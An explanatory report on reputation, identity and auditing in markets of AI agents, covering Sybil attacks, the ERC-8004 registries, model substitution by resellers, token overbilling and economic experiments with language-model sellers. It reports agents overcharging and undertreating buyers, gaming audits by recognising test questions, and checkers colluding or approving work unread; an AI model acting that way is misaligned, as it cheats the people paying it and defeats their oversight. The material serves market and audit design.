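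Their model shows why such customs arise. Players meet in random pairs each period. If both cooperate, each gains 1, and if both cheat, neither gains anything. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the victim loses 1. After each period, a fixed share of players, α, leaves and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up the full history of every name.

With permanent names, players can trust newcomers from the start. They cheat anyone who broke the rules in the previous period and cooperate with everyone else. This rule fails if players can change names freely, because an offender can return as a newcomer and the others will cooperate with it. Players could instead stop cooperating altogether after the first offence, but in a large population somebody would soon make a mistake and end cooperation for everyone.

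Friedman and Resnick's alternative is a rule called "paying your dues". Newcomers cooperate with established players, who sometimes cheat them. Players of equal standing cooperate with each other. An established player that cheats when the rule forbids it loses its standing and has to take a new name and start over as a newcomer. If players last ten periods on average, established players have to cheat newcomers in about 58% of periods for the threat of starting over to deter forbidden cheating.

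This rule wastes some of the gains from cooperation, but Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium does noticeably better in a large population that makes occasional mistakes. Players would cheat and start again under a new name unless an established name were worth enough more than a new one to outweigh the gain from cheating. Letting established players exploit newcomers creates that difference with the least waste, because part of what the newcomer loses goes to somebody else. Starting newcomers on low-value jobs wastes more, because nobody receives the forgone gains.

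The lost share of the gains is α/(2 − α), which depends on how long players stay.

| Average stay | Loss compared with full cooperation |
|---|---|
| 4 periods | 14% |
| 10 periods | 5% |
| 100 periods | 0.5% |

Hu and colleagues overstate the proof when they cite it as showing that cooperation collapses if players can change names freely. In the proof, each player loses only about half of one period's gain over its whole stay. The loss is larger in markets where agents come and go quickly.

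Low pay for newcomers also gives them little reason to be careful on their first job, a weakness that the model leaves out. Suppose buyers pay the testing agent only its cost of 4 dollars on each of its first few jobs. On the first job, it has no reputation to lose. If a buyer catches it testing carelessly, it has to repeat one low-paid job, which costs it at most 6 dollars. With a one in ten chance of being caught, the average loss is at most 60 cents. Carelessness saves it 3 dollars, so the first buyers will get careless tests.

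An entry fee avoids this because the newcomer pays before it starts, but no single fee suits everyone. Friedman and Resnick consider a market in which money matters a hundred times less to wealthy players than to poor ones. If players stay ten periods on average, a fee must exceed 100 units to deter the wealthy, even when every offence is detected. The game is worth at most 10 units to a poor player, so poor players never join. Likewise, a fee that a hobbyist with one agent can afford may be too small to deter a large company.

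Dues become unnecessary if a trusted intermediary issues each participant only one name and players refuse to cooperate with anybody who uses an ordinary name. A newcomer with an issued name can't later escape a bad record by changing names, so others can trust it immediately. In the running example, it could charge the full 10 dollars for its first job. For AI agents, the intermediary would have to issue one name per deployer, because a thousand copies of an agent could otherwise claim a thousand names. It would also need to notice when one owner applies through several companies.

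### Many copies under many names

The testing agent's deployer could mount a Sybil attack by opening fifty accounts that pose as buyers. Each account would hire the agent for 10 dollars and praise its work. The money would return to the deployer, so the fake record would cost only the transaction fees. The deployer could just as easily use the accounts for a Sybil attack on a rival by condemning the rival's work.

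Hu and colleagues trace the formal treatment of the problem to a 2002 paper by John Douceur, which showed that one party can always create as many identities as it likes unless a central authority limits them. They also cite a 2005 proof by Cheng and Friedman that no useful reputation score can resist such attacks if it treats all participants alike. An attacker can copy the whole market with fake accounts and take the place of the top-rated agent in the copy. A score based only on the pattern of ratings must then rank the attacker and the real top-rated agent equally.

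A buyer can judge unfamiliar accounts by starting from accounts it already trusts. *AgentValve* (2026) applies this idea to payments by limiting how much honest agents will risk on others. If honest agents have extended 50 dollars of trust to a group of accounts, adding ten thousand fake accounts to the group can't increase that sum. An ordinary reputation score doesn't limit how much an agent relying on it may risk. Such a limit is hard on honest newcomers nobody has vouched for.

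Copies can mislead a buyer even when nobody intends it. The ticket company might hire two testing agents from different deployers so that each can catch what the other misses. But Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 index of AI agents in which most products run on three model families, GPT, Claude and Gemini. Two agents built on the same model may well overlook the same fault. Each agent's record is then also evidence about the other, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

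### Names for sale

Kreps argued that an owner who can sell a good name on retiring has a reason to take care until the end. But it matters who buys the name. Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, studied a market in which a firm's name is its only asset and customers can't see when ownership changes. In that market, good names always find buyers, and some of those buyers are always weak firms. If only strong firms bought good names, customers would pay extra to any firm that had one. Weak firms would then want the names at least as much as strong firms, because a strong firm can earn a good record by itself.

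Using a model in *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism*, Tadelis (2002) found that the chance to sell a name gives owners near retirement the same incentive to work hard as young owners. This result depends partly on secrecy, because the market for names can collapse if customers learn of the sales, according to the working-paper version. A rule that forces sellers to disclose every change of owner could therefore weaken the incentive to work hard near retirement.

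Other models reach different conclusions. In the equilibrium Hakenes and Peitz (2004) describe, customers see the change of owner but stay, because they correctly expect the new owner to be good as well. Marvel and Ye (2008), in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and the Value of Reputation*, find that selling names has drawbacks even when it works. Firms collect more when they sell their names but earn smaller premiums for good work while they are active, and fewer firms typically enter the market. When entry is expensive, a ban on selling names leaves society better off.

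In the models, an owner's quality matters because the owner does or directs the work. With an AI agent, the buyer of a name may also receive the model settings, instructions and memory that produced its record, so the work needn't change. Or the buyer may get only the name and attach it to a cheaper system. The ticket company needs to know which of these happened more than it needs to know who the new owner is.

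### Who answers for a copy?

A deployer can also expand by copying a successful agent, and the market then needs a rule for whether the copy shares the original's record, debts and duties. Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, simulated three possible rules. Sixteen providers and sixteen exact copies of their route-planning skill served eight customers, who posted 64 tasks with payment set aside in advance. The tasks competed for four computing slots.

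| How the rules treat the copy | Who owes the work | Who receives the payment | Participants at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a new, independent supplier | The copy | The copy | 40 |
| As licensed capacity | A temporary worker that exists for one task and has no account | The original's owner | 24, plus 64 temporary workers |
| As a successor | The original and its successors together | Whichever of them does the work | 40 |

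A successor inherited its source's standing commitment but not its money or later history. The technical work, including the routes and completion times, was identical under all three rules, so a buyer looking only at the results couldn't have told which rule applied.

The differences would matter if something went wrong, such as a copy of the testing agent skipping the refund tests. Under the first rule, the buyer can blame only the copy, which may have no record or money to lose. Under the second, the worker owes the tests but has no account, and the owner collects the fee without owing the tests, so the market would need a further rule that charges the owner for failures. Under the third, the original has to finish the job if its successor doesn't, which gives its deployer a reason to copy it carefully.

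None of this happened in the simulation, because every task succeeded. Gurney and Morstatter stress that their results do not bear on incentives or efficiency, and they leave open when a copy should inherit a reputation or a liability. In Perrault and Wilder's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol valued a copy without its memories less than itself, so models might not treat a shared duty as their own.

### Identity numbers for agents

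Several proposals would give agents official identities. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) compares such an identity to an aircraft's tail number, which links a plane to its history of incidents and repairs. The paper proposes identifying each instance, defined by a user and a history of interaction, such as one person's chat session. An investigator could then find out which instance a complaint concerns, or whether an outsider had hijacked it. A system's name alone isn't enough, because an attacker can copy the name, and a user account doesn't distinguish between the agents one person may run.

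*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that an ID could carry certificates or a description of the system, and that it would let people act against one harmful agent without shutting down others. Customers might start to demand IDs before they hire an agent, and thieves could steal those IDs.

An instance number helps to trace a fault but is poorly suited to tracking reputation, because every new instance would start with an empty record. Hu and colleagues also object to the comparison with aircraft. A plane's frame stays the same, and changes to it require a new certificate and leave physical traces, whereas a deployer can change an agent's configuration silently. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes an identity that binds together more information, including the operator, the model or software version, the agent's payment authority, its permitted tasks and evidence of past behaviour.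 A buyer could then see who operates the agent and whether the model has changed.

### What happened on the ERC-8004 registries

ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard, has provided the largest public test of agent identities so far. It defines three registries and began operating on 29 January 2026.

1. The identity registry gives an agent a numbered digital token and a link to a file that describes its services. The owner can transfer the token to somebody else.
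2. The reputation registry stores ratings from customers. A rating consists of a number and up to two labels, such as "uptime", with an optional link to evidence of payment. Customers can revoke a rating, but it stays visible.
3. The validation registry is meant to store independent checks of an agent's work.

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents, but no validation registry in operation.

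| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
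| Typical cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most of the registered agents are therefore placeholders. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* cites another 2026 study, by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, which similarly found many registrations and little activity. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes two ways the numbers become inflated. Many addresses register a single agent each and never appear again, while a few addresses register dozens each. A limit on registrations per address would stop only the second.

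The ratings are just as unreliable. The registry's built-in summary takes a plain average and accepts almost any number, so one extreme value can outweigh all the honest ratings. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and Xiong and colleagues calculate that a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero. Even if the registry capped ratings at 100, one more perfect rating would raise the typical agent's average to 90. The only rule against self-praise forbids an agent's owner or operator from rating it, but they can get around this by using a second wallet.

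The Sybil figures are less certain than the rest. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose wallets were first funded by the same source, either directly or through a chain of other wallets. Independent users can also share a source if one company funds accounts for many customers. But many of the larger flagged groups also gave the same scores and labels to one agent after another, which looks automated. The finding that the ratings lack evidence doesn't rely on this method. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent a payment of the type that x402 uses.

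Among the agents on Base whose income the researchers could identify, the median had received only 70 cents in total. Such low stakes may explain why few people left careful ratings, and the study didn't establish whether anybody lost money because of a fake one. Yet ratings on Base were so cheap that 70 cents was 259 times the cost of changing an agent's score.

Xiong and colleagues recommend using medians, fixed scales and ratings tied to a verified payment or task. Proof of payment alone would do little against a deployer that pays its own agent through a second wallet. Their proposal to limit each owner's influence, however many wallets it has, goes further, but it requires the market to find out which wallets have the same owner.

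### Privacy and barriers to entry

Linking every account to its owner would make whitewashing and Sybil attacks much harder, but it would also expose honest firms' confidential business information. Competitors might learn from a complete public record of the ticket company's purchases that its refund system is faulty and which supplier it relies on to fix it. Such a record may be permanent if it is on a public blockchain. Lasting identities can also help agents collude against their deployers, because colluding agents need to recognise each other.

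Friedman and Resnick propose one-time names as a way to keep a record without revealing who is behind it. They use an envelope and a sheet of carbon paper to illustrate the encryption technique involved, a blind signature.

1. The deployer writes a new pseudonym on a sheet, seals it in an envelope with the carbon paper, and signs the outside with its real name.
2. The intermediary checks the signature and confirms that this deployer has never received a pseudonym before.
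3. The intermediary signs the unopened envelope. The carbon paper transfers its signature to the sheet inside.
4. The deployer opens the envelope and shows the signed sheet to buyers.

Buyers know that the deployer has only one such pseudonym. The intermediary knows that the deployer has one but doesn't know which one it is. The intermediary could still guess by watching which new pseudonym appears next, so the deployer should wait a random time before using its own.

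Market operators also have to decide how widely one name applies. Friedman and Resnick ask whether a seller should have one identity for eBay's Beanie Baby auctions, for all of eBay or for every auction site. A broad identity gives buyers more history and makes a bad record harder to escape, but it also connects activities that the owner may have good reasons to keep apart. With separate names, a deployer of AI agents could, for example, keep its software testing apart from its medical research, but a cheat expelled from the first market could start afresh in the second.

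The intermediary would have considerable power over entry. It has to be a monopolist or share its list of names with competitors, because participants could otherwise collect one name from each. Friedman and Resnick suggest auctioning the role with a fixed fee per name and regular audits. Even if the intermediary is honest, a buyer that suffers a loss can ruin the pseudonym's reputation but can't find out whom to sue.

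## Can a buyer tell who did the work and how well?

Even if the ticket company knows whom it hired, it may not know who did the work. The testing agent can pass the job to another agent, or use a cheaper model than the one it advertises. The company may also be unable to judge the tests it receives. Economists call a service a credence good when the customer can't tell, even afterwards, whether it was what they needed. Car repair is a common example.

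### Hidden suppliers and substituted models

The best evidence on hidden suppliers comes from resellers of language models. A reseller accepts a request for a named model, forwards it to a supplier of its choice and returns the answer. The buyer sees only the model's name, the price and the answer. Smaller models cost less to run, as do quantized models, which store their numbers with less precision, so a reseller can secretly substitute one and keep the difference.

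Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (*Real Money, Fake Models*, 2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers of AI models whose services appeared in 187 research papers. In late 2025 they tested eight models from each of three popular resellers by comparing the models' answers to a set of questions with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers most resembled those of a different model from the one sold. For example, one reseller charged 9% more than OpenAI's own price for GPT-4o mini, but the answers resembled those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Two resellers sold DeepSeek's reasoning model but appeared to deliver the version that doesn't reason.

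A resemblance suggests substitution but doesn't prove it. When Zhang and colleagues tried the method on services whose models they knew, it wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of substitutions. It may have been less reliable on the real resellers. Four of the 11 mismatches pointed to a larger or newer model from the same family, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini, and a reseller cutting costs has little reason to make that kind of switch. Two services sold as GPT-5 resembled a small open model called GLM-4-9B, yet they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on competition mathematics, which is surprisingly close for such a small model.

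A reseller may itself buy from another reseller. Eleven of the 17 services ran on open-source software that makes it easy to resell access again, so a reseller may not know which model answered either. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) cites a proposal for signed usage records that would attribute token use to particular agents and delegation chains. Such records could show the ticket company that its testing agent hired a data agent. But a signature only proves who issued a record, and a supplier that wants to stay hidden can choose not to issue one.

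### Bills for tokens nobody sees

Many language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Providers usually charge for every token of this reasoning but show the buyer only a summary, so the buyer has to trust the provider's token count. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) gives an example of a request that used 2,624 reasoning tokens.

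Even when the buyer can see the text, the token count can be disputed, because the same word can be split into tokens in more than one way. A model might produce "refund" as one token, and the provider could report it as two, "re" and "fund". *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) tested this on answers to 600 prompts and found that a provider could bill for extra tokens while reporting only plausible splits.

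Researchers have proposed ways to audit such bills. In one, *CoIn* (2025), a trusted third party checks the hidden reasoning for the user. Hoque, Zhang and colleagues tested *CoIn* and two other methods in *Token Inflation* (2026) by acting as a dishonest provider. They could raise the reported count of hidden tokens by 1,469% on average without *CoIn* detecting it, which would turn an honest bill of $100 into one of about $1,569. They could still raise the count by 51% against a method for cases where the user can read all the reasoning.

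These methods fail because they rely on evidence that the provider supplies or influences. A provider can therefore look for a false report that will pass. Hoque and colleagues ran their tests on public datasets, so they showed that overbilling could escape these audits, but not that any company overbills. The evidence for substitution is stronger, because Zhang and colleagues tested commercial services.

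The ticket company could avoid padded bills by paying a fixed 10 dollars for the tests, but this wouldn't remove the temptation to use a cheaper model.

### An experiment with services that buyers cannot judge

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) puts language models into a standard economic game about credence goods. Four sellers compete for four buyers, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 plays all eight. Each buyer has a small or a big problem, with equal probability, and doesn't know which. A seller can diagnose the problem perfectly at no cost. It then chooses between two treatments.

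| | Cost to the seller | Solves a small problem | Solves a big problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap treatment | $2 | Yes | No |
| Expensive treatment | $6 | Yes | Yes |

Sellers first post a price for each treatment. A buyer then either picks a seller or stays away and gets 1.60 dollars. A buyer who picks a seller gets 10 dollars if the problem is solved and nothing if it isn't, but pays either way.

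A seller can cheat by undertreating (using the cheap treatment on a big problem), overtreating (using the expensive treatment on a small problem), or overcharging (using the cheap treatment and billing for the expensive one). Erlei and Meub compared a market without rules to one with verifiability and one with liability. Under verifiability, the buyer can see which treatment it received, so the seller can't overcharge. Under liability, the seller must solve the problem, so it can't undertreat.

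In theory, verifiability is enough to make sellers honest. Suppose a seller charges 3 dollars for a treatment that costs it 2, and 7 dollars for one that costs it 6. It earns 1 dollar either way, so it has no reason to choose the wrong treatment. Buyers who understand this prefer such a seller to one that earns more from one of the treatments, so competition should push all sellers toward equal profits on both.

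Erlei and Meub also varied the sellers' instructions. They gave some sellers no goal and told others to maximise their own payoff, to "only care about fairness" between themselves and the buyer, or to maximise the two sides' total payoff. In the single-round version, they ran 50 markets for each combination of rule and instruction.

Without rules, the single-round market usually collapsed. Selfish sellers and sellers with no stated goal always planned to use the cheap treatment and bill for the expensive one, and buyers stayed away from them. Buyers also avoided the fair sellers, who were mostly honest but charged too much. Only sellers that maximised the total payoff found customers, and they did so by charging less than their costs.

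Verifiability did not work as predicted. Selfish sellers charged on average 5 dollars for the cheap treatment and 9 for the expensive one, earning 3 dollars from either, yet no buyer chose them. The buyers were right to stay away, because these sellers often planned to cheat anyway. Sellers with no stated goal charged 4 and 7 dollars, and every buyer chose one. But these sellers earned 2 dollars from the cheap treatment and only 1 from the expensive one, so buyers should have expected to get the cheap one. A buyer that always gets the cheap treatment gains 1 dollar on average, less than it would by staying away. Under liability, all buyers took part, and overcharging only moved money from buyers to the sellers that did it.

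### Sixteen rounds, with and without reputation

In the repeated version, the same eight agents played 16 rounds, with 15 markets for each combination. Erlei and Meub left out liability because it had already solved the problem. In half the markets, buyers could recognise sellers from one round to the next and remember how each had treated them, but they couldn't see how sellers had treated other buyers. Buyers learned their payoff after each round, so they could then notice undertreatment.

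The comparison with people uses an experiment that Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter published in 2011. The first number in each cell is the share of big problems that sellers undertreated. The second is the market's total income per round in dollars, calculated from the average profits that Erlei and Meub report. If sellers treated every buyer honestly, that total would be 24 dollars.

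| Sellers | No rule | Reputation | Verifiability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73%, 14.3 | 64%, 14.4 | 53%, 16.6 | 36%, 18.0 |
| GPT-5.1 with no stated goal | 100%, 14.6 | 87%, 20.2 | 100%, 8.0 | 99%, 15.2 |
| GPT-5.1, selfish | 100%, 15.2 | 100%, 9.8 | 97%, 9.9 | 100%, 12.6 |
| GPT-5.1, fair | 2%, 22.2 | 5%, 21.4 | 0%, 19.6 | 2%, 21.0 |
| GPT-5.1, maximising total payoff | 6%, 21.7 | 3%, 21.4 | 3%, 23.5 | 13%, 21.2 |

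The sellers' instructions mattered far more than the rules. Reputation and verifiability both reduced undertreatment among people. Among agents with no stated goal, only reputation without verifiability made a visible difference, and even then 87% of big problems went unsolved. Verifiability lowered income in these agents' market.

Buyers seem to be a large part of the reason. As prices fell over the first few rounds, most buyers entered the market and chose largely by price, even after sellers had cheated them. In the selfish market with reputation, the four buyers together earned 55 dollars over the 16 rounds, but they would have earned 102 by staying out. In most of the agent markets, each seller with any customers served about three of the four buyers, compared with about one and a half among people. An honest seller that charged a little more would have struggled to find work.

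Erlei and Meub report that, in the market without rules, efficiency was 47% for agents with no stated goal and 13% for people. Part of this gap comes from the measure, which counts only income above what everyone would earn without trade. It therefore excludes the 1.60 dollars that human sellers received even when nobody hired them. Total income in the two markets was almost the same.

Deployers may not keep using the kinder instructions in a real market, because sellers that maximised the total payoff lost money without verifiability. Under verifiability, however, fair sellers earned more than selfish ones (0.85 dollars a round compared with 0.54, both without reputation). This doesn't show that a fair seller would earn more than selfish rivals in the same market, because all four sellers in a market had the same instructions. The experiment also used a single model, told it to play a role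 and announced the last round in advance, so the results may differ with other models or in other conditions.

The ticket company is in a harder position than the simulated buyers, who learned after each round whether their problem was solved. A fault in the refund code may stay hidden for months.

### Checking the work itself

A buyer can check either the work or the computation that produced it. The table compares six methods.

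| Check | What a pass supports | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tests written beforehand | The work is right on the cases tested | Somebody has to know the answers already |
| Duplicate work | Two suppliers reached the same result | A second fee |
| Random spot checks | The inspected jobs were good, and probably most others | Thorough review of a few jobs |
| Statistical test of model identity | The answers resemble those of the promised model | A few hundred short requests |
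| Attested hardware | The promised software and model ran | Special chips and somewhat slower computing |
| Cryptographic proof | The output came from the promised computation | Heavy computing for each proof |

The ticket company's agent could check the delivered tests by planting three known faults in a copy of the checkout program and seeing whether the tests find them. Suppose careful tests find each fault 95% of the time and careless ones 40% of the time. If the buyer requires the tests to find all three faults, it accepts only 6% of careless jobs but rejects 14% of careful ones. If it requires at least two, it rejects fewer than 1% of careful jobs but accepts 35% of careless ones.

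The buyer needs new faults each time. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out that a provider can learn to recognise well-known test questions, then answer those with the promised model and everything else with a cheaper one. Tests of this kind are also of little use for the research on tax rules, since a buyer that already knew the answers wouldn't need the research.

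For such work, the company could hire two researchers and compare their findings, at twice the price. If the findings disagree, the company knows that something is wrong but not which researcher is at fault. Agreement can also mislead, because two testing agents that both skip the refunds will report that everything passed.

The buyer also has to compare conclusions rather than wording, because treating every difference in wording as cheating would lead it to accuse honest suppliers. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to several providers and to their own copies of the same models, using settings meant to remove randomness. The answers never matched exactly, probably because providers run the models on different software and hardware.

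With random spot checks, the buyer pays to review only some of the jobs. Suppose the company has an expert review one job in ten for 30 dollars, which adds 3 dollars to the average cost of a job. If the expert recognises four out of five careless jobs, the probability of detecting a careless job is 8%. Careful work would then be more profitable than careless work for a testing agent paid in advance only if the agent expected about six more jobs from this buyer. The company should choose which jobs to review after delivery, because an agent that knows which job the expert will see can do only that one carefully.

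### Checking which model ran

Asking a model to identify itself is the easiest identity check, but among the weakest. Cai and colleagues found that models' answers usually gave the correct family name but weren't reliable about size or precision, and that a hidden instruction could make a model give a false identity. A classifier trained to distinguish a full-precision model's text from its quantized version's did no better than guessing. Ordinary benchmarks barely separated the two versions either. On a broad set of exam questions, Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% at full precision and 77.8% when quantized.

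*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that relies on language models being bad at choosing at random. A model that has to pick a number, letter or colour from a list picks some options more often than others, and which ones it favours differs from model to model. The test has four steps.

1. The auditor puts five such questions to the official service 1,000 times each and records how often each answer appears.
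2. It puts the same questions to the reseller 50 times each.
3. For each question, a standard statistical test gives a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if both services behave identically.
4. The auditor combines the five p-values, p₁ to p₅, into one score:

T = (1/5) × Σ tan[π(½ − pⱼ)].

A very small p-value makes its term in T very large, so one revealing question can be enough to make the combined p-value small. If one p-value is 0.0001 and the other four are 0.5, T is about 637, which gives a combined p-value of 0.0005. A plain average would be 0.4, too high to show the difference.

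Miao and colleagues tried this on 16 current models, including pairs from the same family. With 250 requests, they reached the right decision more than 99.5% of the time on the four models they examined more closely. For those four, an audit cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents. Recording the official model's answers cost up to 96 cents, but the auditor can reuse them.

The test detects a difference in behaviour but can't identify the cause. Some models failed it after even a small change in settings. A reseller could also pass by recognising the test questions and sending only those to the real model. The test is even harder to apply to an agent that sells finished work, because the agent adds its own instructions and tools to the model. Its answers may therefore differ from the official ones even if it uses the model it promised.

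Attested hardware gives stronger evidence. The model runs in a protected part of a chip, which measures the loaded software and model weights and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The buyer compares this measurement with a published one. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia processor with and without this protection. The protection reduced tokens per second by about 15% with a single request and about 3% with 64 requests at once. The buyer can use this check only if the provider offers it, and has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider.

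The same hardware could count tokens and sign the total, which Hoque and colleagues propose as a defence against overbilling. The signed total would settle how many tokens of visible text the provider can charge for. It isn't enough for hidden reasoning, because a provider could send invented text through the counter. The provider would also have to prove that the model produced the text while answering the request.

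A cryptographic proof can show which model produced an answer, without special hardware. The provider commits to a model in advance, then produces a mathematical proof that the answer came from running that model on the buyer's request. The buyer can verify the proof without seeing the model's weights. According to Cai and colleagues, such proofs still require a great deal of extra computing for large models.

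*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work of checking by auditing only a small share of requests, and reports that this slows the service by less than 1%. If an auditor checks a random 1% of requests and every check is conclusive, a provider that cheats on 300 requests has about a 5% chance of escaping. One that cheats on only ten has about a 90% chance of escaping, so the method works best against providers that cheat often.

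### The right model can still do bad work

None of these identity checks shows that the work is good. When Zhang and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash through three resellers, the answers from all three matched the right model, but accuracy on a set of medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% through Google's own service. They suspect that the resellers turned off or sharply limited the model's reasoning to save money, which the identity test wasn't designed to detect.

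Attested hardware could reveal such a limit if the signed measurement covered the settings as well as the model. But the ticket company would still not know whether the testing agent had tested refunds in foreign currency. Even with proof that the agreed model followed its instructions, the work could still be bad because the instructions were poor, the model had too little information about the job or it made a mistake. When treatment was verifiable in Erlei and Meub's experiment, buyers knew for certain which treatment they received, but sellers with no stated goal still undertreated nearly every big problem.

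Proof of identity is most useful when the buyer already knows how well a model does a kind of work and wants to be sure of getting the same model again. It also makes an agent's past record more informative, because a deployer can't silently replace the model that earned it.

### When the checker is also a subcontractor

If the ticket company lacks the skill to check the tests, it may hire another agent to do it. That agent also has an incentive to cut corners. Suppose a proper check costs it 1 dollar in computing, and 95% of the tests it receives are good. If it approves everything without looking, it saves the dollar and is right 95% of the time. As the testing agents improve, approving everything leads to fewer errors, so it becomes harder to notice that the tests aren't being checked.

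The buyer can test the checker by sending it work that the buyer knows is bad. If one job in twenty is a test, a checker that approves everything will be caught on 5% of its jobs. It must then lose at least 20 dollars in business or penalties each time it is caught, or approving everything will still be more profitable. The test jobs must also look like ordinary ones, and somebody has to create them.

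A checker might also subcontract the check to a cheaper agent without telling the buyer, perhaps to one that runs on the same model as the testing agent and overlooks the same faults. If suppliers' identities stay hidden, the checker could even unknowingly hire the testing agent's own deployer. A checker that knows the testing agent may also agree to approve its work for a share of the fee.

The market for language models already has an early version of this problem. Zhang and colleagues found that some resellers display "model verification passed" badges on their price pages, and that independent websites now offer to test whether a service supplies the model it claims to. A buyer who relies on a badge has to trust whoever issued it, and Zhang and colleagues describe the resellers' compliance claims as unverifiable. An independent test is more useful if the buyer can repeat it, and buyers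 can often afford to because an audit costs a few cents.

The stakes are higher when a checker controls payment, as the evaluator does in ERC-8183. If a second checker is added to watch the first, the buyer then has to trust the second, unless someone in the chain has independent evidence. That evidence could be a fault the buyer planted, a proof the buyer can verify with its own software, or a customer's complaint about a wrong refund.

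## Do contracts, deposits and mediators work better than reputation?

A reputation deters cheating only if an agent expects more work and later buyers act on its record. Contracts, deposits and mediators can deter cheating even on a single job, because they change what the agent earns from that job. For example, an agent about to shut down for good has no reputation to protect, but a deposit can still deter it from cheating because its deployer wants the money back.

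*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts as cooperation mechanisms, meaning changes to a game's rules that let selfish agents do well by cooperating. It tested each mechanism on the same games with the same language models.

### Four mechanisms in one game

One of the games was a prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 3 and the other earns nothing. In a single round, a player therefore earns 1 point more by defecting, whatever the other does.

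With repetition, the same two players have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. Suppose each cooperates until the other defects, and defects from then on. A player that defects gains 1 point now but loses 1 point in every later round, which adds up to 4 points on average.

Under the reputation mechanism, players change partners every round and see some of each new partner's history. The basic version shows the partner's last few games. The extended version also shows what the partner's opponents in those games had done beforehand, which can help players tell justified punishment from cheating.

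With mediation, a player can hand its decision to a third party that follows a published rule. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player that delegates alone. The table shows what a player earns.

| Own choice | Other delegates | Other cooperates alone | Other defects alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate alone | 0 | 2 | 0 |
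| Defect alone | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating to the mediator is never worse than the alternatives, and it is better if the other player delegates too. If only one player delegates, the mediator must not cooperate on that player's behalf, because the other player could then defect and earn 3.

With a contract, the players agree on payments that depend on what each does. Suppose whoever defects must pay the other player 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 1 point instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0. Any payment above 1 point makes cooperation the better choice, whatever the other player does.

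In the ticket company's deal, the payment would have to be more than 3 dollars for careless tests and more than 10 dollars for an unpaid bill. A mediator is harder to arrange, because a marketplace could pay the bill on the company's behalf but could test carefully on the testing agent's behalf only if it controlled the agent's computing.

Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four mechanisms can work in theory. If a game has a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that every player prefers to it, each mechanism lets the players reach the preferred outcome in a subgame perfect equilibrium, where no player ever gains by changing its plan alone, even after somebody has broken the agreement. Repetition and reputation also need a high enough chance of further rounds. The proof for reputation requires the extended records, with no limit on how far back they go.

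The ticket company's deal qualifies, since both sides prefer careful work and fair payment to careless work and refusal to pay. But the bad outcome is still an equilibrium, because an agent that expects its partner to reject every contract and then defect can do no better than to defect too.

### How well the models used them

Tewolde and colleagues tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points and ran every possible match-up three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

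There were four games besides the prisoner's dilemma. In the traveler's dilemma, each of two sellers gains by undercutting the other's price. In the public goods game, three players decide whether to contribute to a shared pool. In the trust game, one player decides whether to entrust money to another, who can share the returns or keep them. In the stag hunt, cooperating is best for anyone who expects the other player to cooperate. This game served as a check and doesn't count toward the scores.

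For mediation and contracts, each model had to propose its own terms. The models then voted for every proposal they approved of and played under the winning proposal. A contract took effect only if every player accepted it.

In the table, a score of 0 means the players earned what they would if all defected, and 1 means they earned what they would if all cooperated. The scores for single games are calculated from the average payoffs in the study.

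| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveler's dilemma | Public goods | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Extended reputation | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Basic reputation | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

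Contracts have the best average mainly because of the public goods game, where they did far better than anything else. In the trust game, which most resembles hiring a supplier, repetition came first and contracts third. Most models also had difficulty writing a good contract for that game. Claude's proposals made cooperation stable 83% of the time, while the other models' proposals did so 50 to 67% of the time.

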